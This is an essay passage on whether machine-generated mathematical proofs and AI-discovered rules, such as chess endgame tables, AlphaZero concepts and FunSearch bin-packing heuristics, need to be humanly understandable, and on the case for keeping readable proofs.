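When a judge compares two proofs with equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen as more explanatory. A proof that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance of being chosen. If judges choose for unrelated reasons, the scores bunch together, and two halves of the group rank the proofs differently. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues report extremely high agreement. They also found that some of the mathematicians' judgements conflicted with what philosophers had claimed about particular types of proof.

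The results can be reconciled, since two people may agree that one proof explains more than another but disagree about whether either explains much. Comparing two proofs of one theorem is also easier than rating how "elegant" a single proof is on a scale. The agreement doesn't refute van Fraassen, because 38 professional mathematicians may well have had the same question in mind, and a student might have ranked the proofs differently.

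Comparative judgement suggests that people can judge how well a proof explains a theorem without first defining explanation. But the method needs several proofs of the same theorem and judges who can read all of them. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had a single machine-checked proof and no judges who could read it.

### Machine proofs that people could explain

In July 2026 Alpöge announced an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps from a space to itself. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches and flips small regions. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. In the counterexample the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place (Fortune, 2026). A mathematician can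 check this by calculating. But Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that AI models give you the "how" without the "why".

A machine result can be surveyable and still explain very little. Some counterexamples explain more, including another from that summer. The HRT conjecture, named after Heil, Ramanathan and Topiwala, concerns functions that die away in both directions. The conjecture was that if you shift several copies of such a function in time and frequency, each by a different amount, and multiply them by constants that aren't all zero, the copies can never cancel out completely. Faulhuber, Petersen and two colleagues used AI to find twelve copies that do, then wrote the final arguments by hand and included a readable overview.

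Tao (2026), in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, shows that earlier theorems left little room for a counterexample. One says that the copies can't cancel if all the shifts lie on a regular grid, and in the counterexample eleven of the twelve do. Others rule out a function that dies away much faster than this one. This tells a reader where a counterexample had to be, though it doesn't fully explain why these particular copies cancel.

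Other machine proofs have taken little work to understand. Erdős problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers that generalise the primes, had been unsolved for 60 years when Liam Price, an amateur, gave it to the language model GPT-5.4 Pro. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model produced a correct proof in less than a page. People had started by framing the problem in terms of probability, as Paul Erdős had, but the model used a different approach. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called the result a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

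Lichtman praised compactness and elegance, which aren't the same as explanation. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes better evidence of explanation, from algebraic geometry. Ravi Vakil and colleagues asked systems built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of something they had noticed about ways of placing a sphere inside certain spaces. Vakil said they could follow the proof line by line and that it "made clear a structure that was not obvious at the time". From that structure they saw how a much more general argument should go. They sketched it, and the model filled in the details. This is close to what Steiner asked for, since the mathematicians could change the theorem and see how the proof had to change with it.

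### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the zeta function has no zeros with real part 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that, for some fixed number less than 1, no zero has a larger real part. One of OpenAI's papers gives 7/8 as such a number, and the other gives 11/12.

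Number theorists could soon say roughly what was in the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that it would. Some of its techniques came from Dunn's work with Maksym Radziwiłł, so two of the people best placed to read the proof already knew part of it.

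Quanta may overstate slightly when it says that human experts have "unpacked" the proof. Four days after the article appeared, Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed the 11/12 paper was correct but was still trying to understand "what makes the model's arguments work". Knowing which ideas a proof combines is a large part of understanding it, but Dunn evidently wanted to know why the combination works.

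In November, Ji (2026) set out to give a shorter and more readable proof in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)*. Ji studies a weighted sum S(X), whose terms run up to a size of about X. A zero with real part β would force S(X) to grow roughly as fast as X^β, so a bound on the growth of S(X) also bounds β. Ji gets this bound by putting S(X) inside a larger sum and estimating the larger sum in two ways. The larger sum is at most about X^1.1146 by one estimate, and about X^0.1163 times S(X), plus some errors, by the other. S(X) can therefore be no larger than about X^0.9983, and the exact exponent is 599/600 once the errors are included.

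That limit is much weaker than 7/8, but any number below 1 is enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Ji's proof is shorter and easier to read partly because it proves this weaker limit, and for one function instead of a whole family. Ji also saved space by applying a published bound on the number of zeros where OpenAI's approach needed separate derivations.

OpenAI's papers rely on cubic Gauss sums, which are sums of complex numbers built from cube roots of 1, and on structure found only in the number system that contains √−3. Ji's version uses fourth roots of 1 and the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The theorem still holds, with a different constant, so it didn't depend on the special structure of the first system. A certificate that the original proof was correct could not have shown this. Since the full Riemann hypothesis now gives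 ½ in place of all these constants, the papers are still useful mostly for what they teach about method.

*Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites several other papers that extended the result within weeks. Such extensions are weaker evidence of human understanding than they would once have been, because an AI system can extend an argument whether or not any person has understood it. One of the papers came from Axiom Math, an AI company.

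### Bad writing and strange ideas

Sometimes explaining the machine's argument is most of the human contribution. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) settled whether a minimum spanning tree can be found in linear time without random choices, a question that had been open for decades. If you know the cost of laying a cable between each pair of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. A linear-time algorithm finds it with an amount of work proportional to the size of the problem. Computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices. The best one without them was slower than linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

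The new algorithm will therefore hardly save anyone time, and most of its value is in its ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the authors as saying that AI produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument carefully, then worked to "simplify and clarify the treatment". Anthropic describes a similar division of labour for an earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function, where two of its mathematicians studied Claude's paper and wrote a concise note on the proof for experts.

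OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, has been much harder to digest. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" in messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the day after the paper's release. Basic claims were scattered throughout it, and she got a usable statement of some of them only by asking another AI model to assemble them. She also found the central construction bizarre and unlike the ones experts had been studying.

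Those are separate complaints, and better writing would fix only the first. Volunteers have begun that work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve OpenAI's papers. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model does. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) blames OpenAI. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did and which steps are new, and that OpenAI didn't bother.

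These cases are good evidence that machine proofs can be readable. But we can't infer much from them about how often people will be able to explain one, because we hear most about the proofs that somebody managed to understand. The quasi-Riemann proof also combined ideas that specialists already knew, and Vakil's team had posed its own problem and knew what to look for. A proof built on an unfamiliar construction may take much longer to understand, however well someone writes it up.

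Human proofs have sometimes been just as hard to understand. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading only a few random bits, even after hearing its authors give talks on it. Irit Dinur later found a better proof with a new, combinatorial argument. Moshkovitz suspects that something similar may be possible for Unique Games, using a code that she considers natural.

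## Rules and strategies that work for no known reason

People also ask machines what to do, such as which chess move to play, which box to put a parcel in, or where to place the mirrors in a detector. The answer is then a rule or a plan. Reading a rule, following it and explaining why it works are separate abilities. Everyone in the print shop can read its rule for choosing the next job and follow it with a pocket calculator, but nobody can explain the square root in it. Most cyclists follow a rule for staying upright that they couldn't write down. Any chess player can read the rule "play the move that forces checkmate soonest" and see why it wins, but in most positions no person can follow it.

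### Perfect play by lookup

A computer can follow that rule when few pieces are left. An endgame table lists every legal arrangement of certain pieces and gives the result of each with perfect play, usually with the number of moves needed. The table for king and queen against king has at most 37,200 arrangements, because rotations and reflections of the board leave only ten different squares for the black king, with at most 60 for the white king and 62 for the queen.

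The program fills in the table backwards, starting with every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks as wins in one the positions in which White, to move, can reach one of those. Next it looks for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a win in one for White. Any position from which White can reach one of these is a win in two, and so on. When the program can't mark anything more, the positions left over are draws. If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a smaller table that it has already finished.

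The white king is on c5, the white queen on h7 and the black king on c8, with White to move. White moves the king to c6. Black can then move only to b8 or d8, and the queen mates on b7 or d7. The program works back from the two mates to the position with the white king on c5, which it marks as a win in two.

The wins become very long with more pieces. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position that takes 517 moves to reach an effectively won position, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. A forced mate in 549 moves followed in 2012. Bourzutschky later searched the eight-piece endings without pawns. The longest win he found took 584 moves, though some people had expected wins of more than 1,000. The chess website Lichess has since put a partial eight-piece table online, which takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes)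 according to Lichess' *Op1*.

*Tablebase revelations* (2026) calls such records "hard-to-fathom". The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move win and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. The table gives a complete reason why each move wins, since you can follow every branch to checkmate. But nobody has found a plan in it, such as driving the king towards a corner, that would let a player win without looking up each move.

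Experts can learn some of the shorter endings. The computer scientist Ken Thompson made a table for queen against rook, an ending in which the side with the queen can always force mate within 35 moves. Tournament players found this ending fairly easy, usually because their opponents didn't know the best defence. In 1978 Thompson's program Belle defended it against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* reports that Browne prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50.

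Browne had a move limit because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Many endgame tables ignore this rule, so some of their longest wins would be draws in a tournament. This failure is easy to foresee because the program's rules are known.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess with all 32 pieces has far too many positions for a table. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although the network was never trained on human games.

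The match may be incomplete, however. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves as best. In each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with lines it had searched and rejected.

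The network turns every position into a long list of numbers. Suppose the list had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 on a rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out the second number, so it scores 5 on the preferred line and 3 on the rejected one. Schut and colleagues searched for a vector that scored higher on the preferred line at every step, or lower at every step if the plan was to avoid something. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which favours vectors with few nonzero entries. They treated each vector chosen this way as a candidate concept.

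The researchers rejected 97.6% of the candidate concepts as no use for teaching. To test a concept, they collected positions in which it seemed to guide AlphaZero's play. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. With the concepts that passed, the earlier version improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

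A second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if the researchers could rebuild its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concept, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

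| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3 by the usual formula. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the gain would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

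The cause of the improvement is less clear. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may have learned only that the solutions to these puzzles tend to look strange. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think such experienced players are less prone to it. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question, but the researchers made that comparison only with the AI students. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it included only four players.

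In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour exposes Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. A strong player can follow this reason, but no one can say the same of most moves in a 584-move win.

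However, this explains only one plan, and the concept is supposed to cover many. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another from the same concept, in which White offers a pawn in front of its own king. So the grandmasters may have learned to follow something that neither they nor the researchers can state.

### Readable rules for packing

A rule written as computer code seems to avoid that problem, because anyone who knows the language can read it. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes many versions of a short program, an evaluator scores them, and the model gets the best ones as examples for its next attempts. One of its tasks was online bin packing, where the aim is to fit items into as few bins as possible. The items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears.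 A standard heuristic, BestFit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it.

The people who built FunSearch said that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested that claim on its packing rules. The easiest to read, c12, is for bins that hold 150 units and items whose sizes are random whole numbers from 20 to 100. It gives each bin a score that depends on how much space the item would leave, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score:

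| Space left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| up to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| more than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose one bin has 60 units free, the others in use are full, and an item of size 45 arrives. BestFit puts it in the open bin and leaves 15 units, which are wasted because no item is smaller than 20. c12 scores that bin 0.97 and an empty bin 0.99, so it puts the item in the empty bin, leaving 105 units there. If the next item has size 58, c12 puts it in the first bin, leaving only 2 units, while BestFit starts a new bin for it. Both rules have now used one new bin, but c12's has 105 units free and BestFit's has 92.

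An empty bin is always available, so c12 never puts an item in a bin where it would leave between 8 and 21 units. This means the four scores from 0.9 to 0.98 don't affect where any item goes, as long as they stay below 0.99. There is no reason why 10 units should score 0.95 and 13 units 0.97.

Herrmann and Pallez reduced c12 to the simple idea of either filling a bin almost completely or leaving enough room for another item. This works because there are no very small items to fill the gaps, and because when many items are still to come, one will probably fit well. In tests with 500 items, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit. With fewer than 90 items it did worse on average, presumably because it left space for items that never came.

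FunSearch's best rule for another set of item sizes, c14, is also short, but much harder to understand. Let s be the item's size, b the space in a bin before the item goes in, and c the largest such space. The rule first calculates

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

for each bin and makes the result negative unless the item fits exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. You could do all of this by hand, so c14 is simulatable, but it's hard to see why a bin's neighbour in the list should matter.

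Herrmann and Pallez, both scheduling specialists, could not work this out from the code. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of WorstFit, which puts an item into the emptiest bin already in use. The two rules often agreed, but c14 tended to open a new bin when WorstFit would have left less than about 20 units of free space. That threshold is not in the code, and even this description of c14 is only approximate. The researchers say they would have had to study a black box, a system whose workings are hidden, in much the same way.

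They then wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. It puts an item into the best-fitting bin if that leaves at most a units of space, and otherwise uses only bins that would have at least about b units left. With a = 5 and b = 24, one version used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on c12's own kind of problem. Another version narrowly beat c14. Tuning the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch had required millions of calls to a language model.

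This is good evidence that reading a rule and understanding it are different, but it doesn't show that FunSearch contributed nothing. Herrmann and Pallez found the main idea of c12 by reading it, and they concede that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find their own, so a machine-written rule can be useful evidence that there is something to explain.

*Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested several packing rules written with language models, and many did poorly outside a narrow range of problems. One of them, c14, did so badly on a set of larger items that Herrmann and Pallez left it off their graph. Their own rule kept working on the distributions they tried, but they chose new thresholds for each one and made no such adjustment to c12 and c14. They could adjust their own rule because they knew what its two thresholds were for.

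### AlphaEvolve and its rivals

FunSearch's successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also improves a population of programs by having language models propose changes and evaluators score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using it mainly in a "search mode", in which the evolved programs are heuristics that look for mathematical objects. If such a program finds an unusually good arrangement of points, mathematicians can check the arrangement and throw the program away without knowing why it worked or whether it would work again.

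They can't do that with a rule that has to keep making decisions. AlphaEvolve has also produced rules for scheduling work in data centres, which *ResearchEVO* (2026) calls "black-box improvements". That paper presents a rival system and argues that specialists can understand, verify and build upon the system's discoveries. One of these discoveries relies on four yes-or-no properties with simple scaling factors.

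Calling a program a "black box" is confusing when people can read its code. An engineer can work out how the program will handle a particular job, find a line that might divide by zero, and remove parts that have no effect, like c12's unused scores. These are good reasons to prefer readable code in a data centre, even if nobody can explain why its schedule is efficient. *ResearchEVO* also calls for that explanation. Its four properties may well provide one, but a rule with known ingredients can still succeed for unfamiliar reasons. The best test would be whether specialists outside the project can predict when the rule will fail.

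People sometimes learn more about their own problem than about the machine's solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had left out of their instructions, because the system kept finding invalid solutions that those constraints would have ruled out. The experts could reject these solutions because they knew the subject well enough to see what was wrong. A missing constraint is harder to notice when the solution looks plausible and nobody knows why it scores well.

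### Experiments designed by machine

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues used a computer to design gravitational-wave detectors, which measure the tiny changes in distance caused by passing ripples in space. A typical detector splits a laser beam, sends the halves along different paths, and recombines them. If a wave changes the length of one path relative to the other, the recombined light changes. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in a journal in 2025) presents 50 new designs that beat human ones in simulation.

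The hard part was searching the possible layouts, because choosing whether to put a mirror in each place gives far too many combinations to try. The researchers instead made most of the settings continuous. A mirror, for instance, can reflect any fraction of the light from 0 to 1, and at 0 it has the same effect as no mirror. A program can then improve the whole design by small adjustments.

A search of this kind can leave a design full of parts that do nothing, so Krenn and colleagues pruned the designs to work out how they operate. If removing a mirror makes no difference to the simulated sensitivity, the mirror is probably not part of why the design works. Such a mirror is the physical equivalent of c12's unused scores. From what remained, the researchers could connect designs to known physical effects, and they identified ideas that nobody had explored before. They published all 50 designs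 as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, hoping that other physicists would find more.

Physicists had an advantage over the people who study c14, because the simulator calculates everything from laws they already know. They lacked only a short account of how the parts work together. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* lists three conditions under which the method should succeed in other fields: a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear objective. None requires anyone to understand a design before choosing it. But a design might score well only because the simulator leaves out some source of noise, and physicists are more likely to notice this if they know which effect the design depends on.

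### Where a rule stops working

A rule that works arguably needs no explanation. A warehouse that uses c12 on suitable items saves about one bin in fifty whether or not anyone there knows why it works. Knowing why the method succeeded also adds nothing to the reliability of an endgame table, where a program has worked out every case, or of a mathematical object that someone can check.

Neither of those conditions holds for c12, because the next day's items may differ from the ones in the tests. Suppose a supplier starts sending many items of size 10. A gap of 15 units is now useful, but c12 still opens a new bin to avoid leaving one. A manager who knows why the rule works can see at once that it needs changing. With only the rule's good record to go on, the manager would have to wait until the record got worse, and might then blame something else.

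More testing can find some of a rule's limits without an explanation of why it works. In *Beyond the Hype*, researchers used a program to generate 100 new packing problems, each of which suited one of ten rules better than the others, to map where each rule does best. But the map covers only the kinds of problem that the program can generate. An explanation can also be wrong, and Herrmann and Pallez present theirs as hypotheses. Those hypotheses did suggest two tests, changing the number of items and changing the size of the smallest one. It would have been hard to know where to start with c14, whose code refers to neither.

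## Whether the human standard deserves to be kept

People who rely on a packing rule like c12 want an explanation because the rule can stop working. That doesn't happen to theorems, so anyone who wants a readable proof must have another reason.

People have used readable answers for at least four purposes: to check that a result is right, to reuse it in further work, to understand it for its own sake, and to teach it to the next generation. The case for dropping the standard rests only on checking and reuse. According to this argument, people had to read proofs because nothing else could check them or build on them, and now that machines do both, the demand for readable proofs is a habit that has outlasted the need for it.

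### Checking and reuse

Machines now do most of the checking of formal proofs, but *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) disputes that this is safe. It reports that Lean's kernel passed invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Later proofs build on whatever the kernel accepts, so one flaw could spread widely. This risk justifies running several independently written checkers, as people did for the Riemann proof, but not going back to human readers, since twelve referees couldn't finish checking Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

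Many machine proofs come only in ordinary prose, so the quality of the writing still affects how easily they can be checked. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a long-standing question in geometry, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Abouzaid had met this problem before as an organiser of First Proof, which set AI systems ten unpublished lemmas early in 2026. The systems solved perhaps eight but also produced thousands of pages of garbage, according to Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, interviewed in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). This reason for wanting readable proofs will weaken as machines formalise more of their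 own work.

People and programs can apply a theorem such as Schoenfeld's bound without knowing why it holds, but they can't reuse a proof's method that way. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then related the question to the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory distinguishes x⁵ − 2 = 0, which the fifth root of 2 solves, from x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, whose solutions can't be written with arithmetic and roots. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas became fundamental throughout the subject. A certificate for Abel's theorem would have answered the question without supplying those ideas.

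Machines can reuse methods too. AI systems extended the quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, whether or not anyone had understood it. Nobody knows whether a machine given only Abel's proof would develop something like Galois's theory. Klainerman doubts it, and asks what error a system could minimise to discover algebra or calculus. That's a fair question, but people can't say what procedure led them to algebra either.

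For people, at least, an unreadable proof can be nearly useless as a starting point. *Even more on AI and math* describes a problem that the writer, a computer scientist, posed in 2015. Nobody solved it until a colleague gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found a proof in about an hour. The proof ran to more than seven pages and introduced so much notation that the computer scientist, a specialist in the area, couldn't keep it all in mind. Proving the result again from scratch seemed easier, and the new proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger. The machine's proof had still helped by showing which answer to prove. But it was much more complicated than the problem required, and someone who had settled for a correct result would not have found that out.

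### Understanding and teaching

In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he and his colleagues were not trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He measured their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) uses the passage as an epigraph. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) takes the idea further, calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs its residue.

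If Thurston was right, the habit argument starts from a false premise, because people wanted readable proofs for more than checking and reuse. Mathematicians' behaviour gives him some support. Emily Riehl said in Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete* that when a proof doesn't explain its theorem, mathematicians look for one that does. She added that people are celebrated almost as much for reproving old theorems as for proving new ones. Avigad notes that this would be hard to explain if proofs served only to establish that theorems are true.

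But mathematicians don't always reward understanding. According to Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and writing expository work counts against people. He quotes G. H. Hardy on the scorn of "the men who make for the men who explain". Riehl and Bessis may both be right, because a new proof of an old theorem is still a proof, whereas an expositor explains somebody else's. Mathematicians also don't want to understand everything. According to *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila, 2026), a month after OpenAI released its hundreds of papers, most of the people Karagila had talked to were in no particular rush to read them. So some of the demand for readable proofs is probably habit, or at least people make it more often than they act on it.

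If you want to understand something for its own sake, a machine can't do it for you, just as nobody else can enjoy a meal for you. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) considers the objection that knowledge might not need people at all, with each machine passing its results to the next. Its reply draws on virtue epistemology, a branch of philosophy that explains knowledge by the abilities of whoever has it. Machines that reliably find truths may have what some of these philosophers call animal knowledge, but to know the results fully, someone must also have a view of how the machines selected them. The paper leaves open that a machine might one day have such a view, so the reply applies to present systems and doesn't show that the knower has to be human.

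Machines can probably do much of the teaching, but students still have to learn the material themselves. New doctoral students usually begin by working through other people's results and extending them, and Klainerman worries that they can now ask an AI system to do most of this. The computer scientist with the two-page proof doubts that it would have been possible without years of proving related results. The post asks whether anyone would put in those years if they could press a button and wait an hour. Arpan Sadhukhan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them.

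Even someone who cares only about correct results has a reason to want proofs that people can read. Somebody has to read the 10,000 lines of definitions behind a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture and decide whether they mean what they should, and people learn to do that partly by reading and writing proofs. If a generation left all proofs to machines, it might lose the ability to tell what the machines had proved. This is probably the best practical argument for the standard, because it doesn't depend on valuing understanding for its own sake. But it only supports keeping enough readable proofs to train enough readers, not requiring one for every theorem.

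András Juhász of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he wants to preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

### What a correct proof is worth

The habit argument assumes that a correct proof already serves most of a proof's purposes. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal one. A proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in mathematicians' search for knowledge.

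Weatherall and Wolfson are arguing against what philosophers call the Standard View, on which an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because a corresponding formal proof exists. They think this gets the order wrong. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so fitting into such a system isn't what makes an argument good. The history supports them on the order. *Human mathematics and reasoning machines* recounts that the drive to mechanise mathematics was a response to disquiet around 1900 over paradoxes of infinite sets, among other things. By then, people had been proving theorems for more than two thousand years.

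Yehuda Rav published a thought experiment in 1999 about why correctness might not be enough. He imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true, and thought it would end mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. His argument also relied on the claim that automated provers can't have new ideas, which is hard to maintain now that a language model has settled Erdős problem 1196 by a route that people had missed.

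In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a valuable but incorrect proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. One step concerns an uncoloured country whose four neighbours, going round it, are red, blue, green and yellow. Kempe considered the chain of all countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green ones. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green all along it, which turns the red neighbour green, so the middle country can be red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so he could swap blue and yellow in the same way, starting from the blue neighbour.

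For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two such swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that they can interfere with each other. Kempe's proof had failed, but Heawood used its chains to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken relied on the chains in 1976. A defender of the Standard View could answer that the valuable part of Kempe's argument was the correct part. That seems true, but it is also a reason not to judge a proof only by whether all of it is correct.

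Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that merely generating correct proofs "is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". This looks too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, since a bare certificate would establish every result that assumes it. If no other results depend on a conjecture, a certificate that no one reads may change very little. Their definition of epistemic value is also open to disagreement, because someone who thinks a proof should only certify its theorem won't accept their view of the roles a proof should play.

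Litt has imagined a library, written by superintelligent AI systems, that contains every possible proof and so offers more than Rav's oracle. Visitors could read any of the books but could never write a new proof. Litt wrote that mathematicians "would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", whereas Rav expected his oracle to ruin mathematics. Litt told Howlett that his own job wouldn't change at all, because it is to try to understand things.

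Their predictions differ partly because the oracle gives only verdicts, while the library also gives reasons. Litt's library contains the best proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among countless versions padded with useless steps. Somebody would have to find it, recognise it and learn from it. A machine might find it, and perhaps recognise it too if it could predict what a reader would find illuminating. Only the learning would certainly be left to people, who would have to want to do it or persuade someone to pay for it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student at Bonn, proposes changing the profession to match, by redefining a mathematician as someone who strives to understand how people understand mathematics and by giving credit accordingly.

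### Whether acceptance should wait

These questions became urgent in autumn 2026. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes a Royal Society meeting at which Ben Green of Oxford said that mathematics might have a golden age but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. The dispute had intensified on 8 September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Two weeks later, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it.

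In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026), a mathematician at the City University of New York, distinguishes a demonstration, which shows why a statement is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true, but the people who hold it can't comprehend it and rely on the authority of whatever certified it. Medieval articles of faith met this definition. Gamburd thinks mathematics would change for the worse once mathematicians published such a statement in a journal, gave it a prize and built on it. Gamburd therefore argues that mathematicians should withhold their acceptance, which AI companies want but can't produce themselves.

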